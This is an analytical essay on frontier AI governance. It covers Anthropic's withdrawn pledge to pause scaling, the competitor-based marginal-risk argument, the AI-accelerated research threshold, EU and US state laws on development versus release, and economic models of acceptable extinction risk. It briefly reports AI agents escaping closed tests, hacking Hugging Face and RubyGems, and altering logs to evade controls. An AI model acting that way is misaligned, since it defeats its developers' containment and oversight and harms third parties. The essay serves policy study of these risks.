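Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe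 or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Each level came with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level. Scaling included improving algorithms as well as adding computing power.

The policy also had separate conditions for building and using a model. It distinguished "containment risks", which arise from possessing a model because someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use, from "deployment risks", which arise from using it. Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before training a level 3 model, but it needed deployment measures only before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Unlike Meta's 2025 rule, the condition on training therefore covered harm that could happen without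 a release.

Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would therefore still be below the danger level at the next. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

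Benefits had no role in that decision. Anthropic expected powerful models to be very valuable and said it did not aim to prohibit them, but neither benefits nor the behaviour of rivals could substitute for a missing safeguard. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one. Anthropic allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence.

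Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. Version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do. It also lists more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

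| | 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals' models | Do not excuse Anthropic's own risk | Can form part of the case for going ahead |
| Benefits | No role in the decision | Anthropic must explain whether they justify the risk |
| Main publication | Test results, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |

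The new policy requires Anthropic to explain in each Risk Report "whether, and if so why," it believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". These are the catastrophic risks from training and deployment that remain after safeguards, and Anthropic describes the benefits as benefits to the world. Anthropic has moved from a conditional prohibition towards weighing benefits against harms. But the policy sets no unit or minimum for the benefits, and it does not specify what must happen if they fall short. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead.

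In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, which weakened the case that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

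The third reason is weak on its own. If nobody can build a safeguard, a promise to pause until it exists means a long pause, and Anthropic had told the public that some levels might need research breakthroughs. Anthropic could also have technically kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly dropping the promise was more honest than OpenAI's practice of keeping the word "halt" without defining the standard for resuming.

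Anthropic's models were also getting close to the old thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule this out. An executive explained the change more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported.

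### The argument from competitors

The case for dropping the promise has four steps.

1. Other developers will soon build equally dangerous models, whatever Anthropic does.
2. A pause by Anthropic would therefore remove little of the total risk.
3. It would also have a cost. Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful developers would set the pace.
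4. Anthropic should therefore judge its models only by their marginal risk, the amount they add.

Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause on rivals relies on similar reasoning.

The first step assumes that rivals' progress does not depend much on Anthropic's. Rivals have their own money, chips and researchers, so a pause at Anthropic would not stop them. But they can learn from its products, copy them through distillation, or speed up because they fear falling behind. Anthropic recognises some of this. It removed much of the evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." If a few facts about Anthropic's methods would help competitors,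 its continued progress probably helps them too.

Anthropic also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, so it believes its example can change what rivals do. If so, withdrawing the promise may also influence them. Meta replaced "stop development" six weeks later, though the timing alone does not show that Anthropic's change was the cause. The first step can still hold in a weaker form if a pause by Anthropic would delay its rivals by months but not stop them. That delay would still be useful if safety researchers could do much in that time.

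### When a fourth developer adds risk

The amount of risk one company removes by pausing depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose four companies can each build a similar model, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, as in the opening section.

In the first case, the danger is a terrorist who needs only one of the four models. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if any model is available, and the other three add nothing to it. A company that expects its three rivals to go ahead can correctly say that its own model adds no risk, so building it looks worthwhile if it brings a benefit of 10. But if all four companies reason this way, together they produce benefits of 40 and an expected loss of 50, which is 10 worse than if none of them had built anything.

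In the second case, each company has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its model during development. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 5.9% with three companies and about 7.8% with four, so the fourth company adds about 1.9 percentage points, nearly all of its own risk. The expected harm from that added risk is about 19, more than the benefit of 10, so even a company that counts only marginal risk should not build the model.

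The argument from competitors is therefore stronger for release than for development. An attacker who can already use one model gains little from another like it, but each laboratory that develops a model adds its own risk of an accident. The difference shrinks if all the laboratories share a weakness, as three of them did when they used the same testing contractor. It also shrinks if a company that pauses loses customers, staff and chips to rivals, who then build more. Still, the 2023 promise covered training, where one company's restraint is most likely to reduce the total risk.

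Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If a company makes 50 decisions over several years, and each adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is almost 5%. Someone who looked only at marginal risk might approve all of them. The problem is worse if each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, which Anthropic tried to prevent with a footnote in 2023.

If a rival would soon create the same danger, it would probably soon create most of the same benefits. A company that counts only the risk it adds should therefore count only the benefit it adds, such as getting a medicine to patients a few months earlier. In the first case above, the fourth model may then be worth much less than 10. Anthropic could still claim the influence and safety research in the third step as its own contribution.

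A pause would not destroy all of that contribution. Under the 2023 policy, customers would have kept access to existing models during a pause, and staff would have worked on the missing safeguards. Anthropic would still have had recent models to study. A short pause also seems manageable, since OpenAI held up part of its training in August 2026 and released Astra the following month. A pause that lasted for years would be much more damaging, because investors, customers and researchers might leave. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much its safety research lowers the total risk, or how much of that reduction would be lost in a pause, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

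### Anthropic's replies

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from others. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe its rivals' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the marginal-risk argument harder to use carelessly, but they do not limit how much risk the board may accept.

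Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it can't.

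Neither duty applies if a less careful rival is close behind, which Anthropic considers likely. Clear evidence about rivals is also hard to get, since leading companies keep their strongest models and much of their research secret. A company that wanted to avoid delaying could usually say it was not sure of its lead.

In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither duty applies. Anthropic did pause some training after the incidents with rogue agents, but critics cannot hold it to a pause that it has only promised to consider.

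Anthropic's broader reply is that the problem needs a collective solution. It wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether each argument is good enough. Either this or a coordinated ban would remove the excuse that rivals will carry on. A collective solution is also sensible in the first case above, where no company can reduce the risk by acting alone. But Anthropic could have kept its 2023 promise in place while seeking one, and in the second case the promise would have been useful even without an agreement.

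### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold in the new policy soon became important. Anthropic treats a model as highly capable if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing more of the research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at twice that rate of progress.

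This is a risk of development, and it can grow without any release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the next dangerous ability is a ninefold increase away, and its safeguards take nine months to build. They would be ready three months early at the old rate of progress, but three months late at double that rate.

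In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

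METR's own assessment took 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team examined internal test results, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration from AI over the next year.

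The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. It may also not apply to messier work with no clear right answer. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the unpublished case was stronger than the public one, but outsiders can't check this.

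Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. At the start of November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

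A threshold of exactly two is a poor trigger for a stop when the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could argue for months about whether it had crossed the threshold, while progress continued at the faster rate. The 2023 policy handled this kind of uncertainty better by setting off the warning early to leave a margin. Letting "expect" count as well as "observe" has a similar effect, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that.

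But crossing the threshold no longer requires Anthropic to stop. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that crossed a similar threshold without the required safeguards. Now the main firm consequences are that outsiders must review Risk Reports with significant redactions, and that Anthropic must delay if it clearly leads. Anthropic also plans to improve security, keep more complete records of its development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It says it cannot guarantee safety on its own for AI this advanced.

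Outside review has already been useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. So METR did not think Anthropic should have stopped running those models. Reviewers can correct a weak argument, but the policy gives them no power to halt development if they find a high risk.

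### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

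People with such different views may not have agreed on why Anthropic was unsafe or what it should do next, and the number of signatures does not settle whether a pause would reduce risk. The accusation of racing to be first matters to the argument from competitors because a company that is behind can say that others will build the model anyway, while a company that is ahead may bring the danger forward itself. Under Anthropic's own policy, a clear leader should delay. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. His call is consistent with the view that only a joint slowdown works, but it leaves open what Anthropic should do if the others refuse.

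The statement also shows that breaking a voluntary promise may damage a company's reputation. On the eve of Anthropic's share sale, critics pointed to the exact words it had withdrawn. However, this criticism came nine months after the change, and the damage to Anthropic's reputation did not restore the promise.

### Measuring a slowdown

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

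This makes a promise to stop harder to check. Outsiders can count chips and measure electricity use, but they cannot easily see a better algorithm. A company could keep its training runs below an agreed size and still cross the next capability threshold. The 2023 promise would have covered this, because it defined scaling to include algorithms, but nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed that the company was keeping it. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on all the computing a company uses for experiments, as well as for its largest training runs, might also slow improvements in algorithms. To tell whether the limit was working, inspectors would probably need the kind of access METR had.

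## Laws that regulate release and exempt research

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it was voluntary. Legal duties are harder to drop, but most AI laws apply mainly when a company offers a model to other people. The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but it also gives developers of the most powerful models some duties that begin during training. In late 2026 lawyers and EU officials disagreed about which of these rules applies when an AI agent escapes from a test.

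### Where the EU draws the line

Most of the EU AI Act applies under *Article 2* when one of two events occurs. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, for example by selling access to a chatbot. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to a customer or for the developer's own use, as when a bank builds a program to score its own loan applicants. Only a system, meaning a model together with the software that lets people use it, can be put into service, so a model on its own normally comes under the Act when it is placed on the market.

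Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts two kinds of research. The first exemption covers systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The second covers any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. An introductory recital explains that the law should support innovation and respect freedom of science. The second exemption includes commercial product research but not "testing in real world conditions", and developers must still obey other EU laws.

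Even the Act's outright bans do not forbid building anything. Article 5 prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI for certain purposes. As adopted in 2024, it listed eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerable people in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from personality profiles alone
- building face databases by mass scraping
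- inferring emotions at work or school
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion
- live facial recognition by police in public places

A company could build and test a social scoring system in its laboratory without breaking Article 5 of the EU AI Act. None of the article's eight prohibitions concerns a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under Article 5, benefits can justify a prohibited use of AI only where legislators wrote an exception in advance. For instance, police may use live facial recognition to find a trafficking victim or stop an imminent attack, but they must first weigh the harm of not using it against the effects on people's rights. Social scoring has no such exception, however useful a company's product might be.

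### Duties that begin during training

Additional rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

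Some of these duties start before the model is finished. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. A company that has planned a run of 10²⁶ operations knows before training starts that it will reach the threshold. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the duties to assess risk and secure the model last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the first large pre-training run.

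Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that signatories promise to proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are "acceptable", so the condition applies to building a model as well as releasing it. But each company largely writes its own criteria for "acceptable", a weakness also found in Meta's 2026 rule. Neither the Act's duties nor this promise includes a test in which benefits can outweigh a risk, though a company might let benefits influence how much risk it accepts.

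These duties seem to conflict with the exemption for development before a model reaches the market. One way to reconcile them is to apply the early duties only to models a company plans to sell, and the Commission's FAQ does describe notification as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". Companies would then have a legal reason to keep their most dangerous models private. If a company trained two identical models, one to sell in Europe and one for its own researchers, it would have duties for the first from the start of pre-training but might have none for the second, although the second could escape or be stolen just as easily.

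The Act may still cover some of these private models. According to the FAQ, a model used only inside a company counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act also treats a model as being on the market once a company puts a system containing it into service. In Pistillo's view, companies usually have to build such a system, with tools and permissions, before they can use a model for serious internal work.

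On this reading, the exemption for scientific research is narrow. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. A small model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would count as science, but a model that helps a company build its next commercial model would not. The Act may not cover much of the leading companies' research, however, because it refers to a developer's own use "in the Union" and much of that research takes place in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the law might still apply if staff in Europe used the results, but accepts that the whole question remains open.

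### The dispute over escaped agents

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their agents' hacking insufficient.

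The Commission then asked the two companies more specific questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

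Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when it escapes. The wording of the Act supports this view, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to supply anything to Hugging Face.

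EU officials have given different answers about when the Act applies. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission itself told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

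If a developer tests carelessly but is lucky, the Commission cannot act on the official's view, while on the other view careless testing can itself break the law because the developer failed to assess and reduce a risk. Bloomberg's sources described a theory close to the second view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory fits the purpose of the early duties better, but the Commission must still explain why the exemption does not apply. The European Commission's own introductory page, *Scope and objectives*, says research and development before release are not subject to the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

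The answer may also depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public at the time of the Hugging Face breach. If its launch included Europe, Sol was already on the market there, and OpenAI could hardly claim that its tests came before that. The exemption better protects the internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. The Commission may therefore have its strongest legal case over Sol, even though Sol did less of the damage.

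The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission much. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the Act uses the term for temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An agent that hacks a real company is operating in the real world in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI had planned a closed test and failed to keep it closed.

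OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened in July. The Commission said in the FAQ that until August 2026 it would not treat signatories as breaking the Code merely because they had not fully carried out every commitment. However, this leniency applied to the Code, and the duties in the Act itself were already in force.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its powers fit released models better than private ones. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled, but withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company fixes its safety problems, which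 would let them regulate development directly.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion if sales are $50 billion. A fine that large might make a company more careful about ordinary hacking, but it is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI and Anthropic use to describe a catastrophe.

### California and New York

California came close to regulating both development and release. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties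 from a biological weapon. The same restriction would have applied to internal use for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection assumes that most of the danger comes from how people use a model, so it is much weaker for a model that might escape during training.

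SB 1047's test did not mention benefits, but a court could probably have considered them when interpreting the word "unreasonable", which the bill left undefined. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on negligence, calls a risk unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act. Under that definition, the bill would have worked like the expected-value rule in the opening section, with a court checking the developer's judgement. No court had to decide whether a risk of catastrophe should be an exception to this weighing.

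California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and does not prohibit building or releasing any model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Pistillo notes that the law expressly requires them to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months.

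SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not count. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That category might cover the agents' altered logs, but it would not cover the breach alone.

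SB 53 does not set a limit on risk, so it has no test for whether benefits can justify one. Each company can decide in its framework whether benefits count. It can also weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break its promises secretly, but it wouldn't have stopped Meta from dropping "stop development" or Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

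New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law omits this ban and, like California's SB 53, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

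At the federal level, companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord creates no legal test that could take benefits into account.

| Text | Duties before release | Bar on building or releasing | Do benefits count? |
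|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | Bars sale and use for listed purposes | Only through written exceptions |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Notification, risk assessment, security | No fixed bar, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No stated test |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown ability, safety protocol | Bars release and most internal use at unreasonable risk | Probably, through "unreasonable" |
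| SB 53 | Framework and reports covering internal use | None | No legal test |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol | Bars deployment at unreasonable risk | Probably, through "unreasonable" |
| RAISE Act as amended | Similar to SB 53 | None | No legal test |

The American texts all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer, so many of them may not qualify, depending on how regulators count operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of them.

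### Why lawmakers focus on release

Release is easy to observe because it happens on a known date and regulators can test the same product that customers use. For private tests, regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The EU's scientific advisers worry that many other incidents go unreported.

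But regulators have some ways to observe large training runs. The EU already requires companies to give notice of them, and regulators can check chips and electricity use more easily than they can check what happens in a particular test. Uuk describes an open letter calling on EU leaders to build the EU's own capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Observation would still be difficult, but the law already depends on it for the duties that begin during training.

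Freedom of research is a more serious reason, because a rule on development can stop work that would have harmed nobody, including research on making AI safer. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, wants clearer rules and dissuasive fines for irresponsible companies but does not want to ban research.

A limit based on a model's size could protect most researchers without exempting the largest companies. The Commission raised an earlier figure for its general-purpose model computing threshold partly because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the smaller models on its list. Few universities could afford a model that costs $100 million, so a rule for such models would leave nearly all academic work unaffected, though it could still delay safety research inside the companies.

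Laws on release also protect people who are easier to identify. A customer harmed by a product can show what happened and who sold it, while the victims of a future escape are unknown when training starts. But after the escape, they may be as easy to identify as any customer, as in Hugging Face's case.

### The case for acting earlier

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that checks before release are not enough to deal with theft or with models that hide their abilities in tests. It adds that some AI agents may keep learning while people use them, so a model could change after the checks required by a law that assumes training ends before release. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before work on other dangerous systems begins.

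The Hugging Face breach supports the second proposal more than the first, because a law requiring better protection during tests might have prevented it. SB 1047 included a modest version of this idea. It required developers to be able to shut a model down before they began training it, although that ability is of little use if nobody notices that the model has escaped.

Commission officials compare an escaped model to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny. The comparison supports rules that apply earlier than the ones the unnamed official described. EU law on genetically modified microbes requires laboratories to assess the risk, use containment suited to it, and get the authorities' consent before starting the more dangerous kinds of work. That consent is easier to design for microbes because scientists know a good deal about how dangerous an organism is before they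 grow it. An AI developer may only learn what its model can do partway through training, so regulators would have to follow any initial approval with further checks as the model became more capable.

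## Two models of how much risk the benefits would justify

The laws on frontier AI models mostly leave open how much danger a model's benefits could justify. Two formal analyses address the extreme case, in which the danger is human extinction and the benefit is a much richer or longer life for everyone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs extinction against economic growth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs it against the deaths that better medicine could prevent. Nobody has measured the risks in either analysis, and Jones calls his own values "completely made up". The analyses are still useful because they show which kinds of benefit could justify a large risk.

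### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person (what people can spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors consume c forever.

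A utility function u(c) gives the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death set at zero. Society chooses T to maximise expected utility, which is proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ·u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It brings a gain of g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The best stopping point is where the cost equals the gain, which gives

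v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as v(c) is below g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by common estimates and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and society should run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

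How rich people must become before v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death, and γ is the curvature parameter. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

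Today's consumption is set to 1. With γ = 1, v(c) is ū + log c, and ū must be 6 to match today's value of v. For v to reach 10, log c must rise to 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over the period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) is ūc − 1 and ū is 7, so v reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is only 11/7 of today's level.

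| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The tolerable risk falls sharply because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today (c = 1) and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth could therefore add no more than 1 to today's utility, whereas extinction would reduce it by 6.

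In a second model, Jones has society choose between adopting the AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, and doing without it forever while growing at the usual 2%. Even if the AI made consumption infinite overnight, the highest acceptable risk would be 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3. With γ = 2, the AI would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%, if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. But after discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large. With γ at 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, which is one reason to prefer the higher values.

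### Why longer lives raise the tolerable risk

AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. Jones therefore considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk that society should accept in the second model.

| Curvature (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
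|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra money does, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk. The model discounts later years by a net 1% a year plus the death rate, which the AI would halve from 1% to 0.5%. The total discount is therefore 2% a year without the AI and 1.5% with it. A constant yearly benefit is worth 50 times its yearly value when discounted at 2%, and about 67 times when discounted at 1.5%. A 25% chance of losing everything lowers the expected value from 67 to 50, the value without the AI, so halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 25%.

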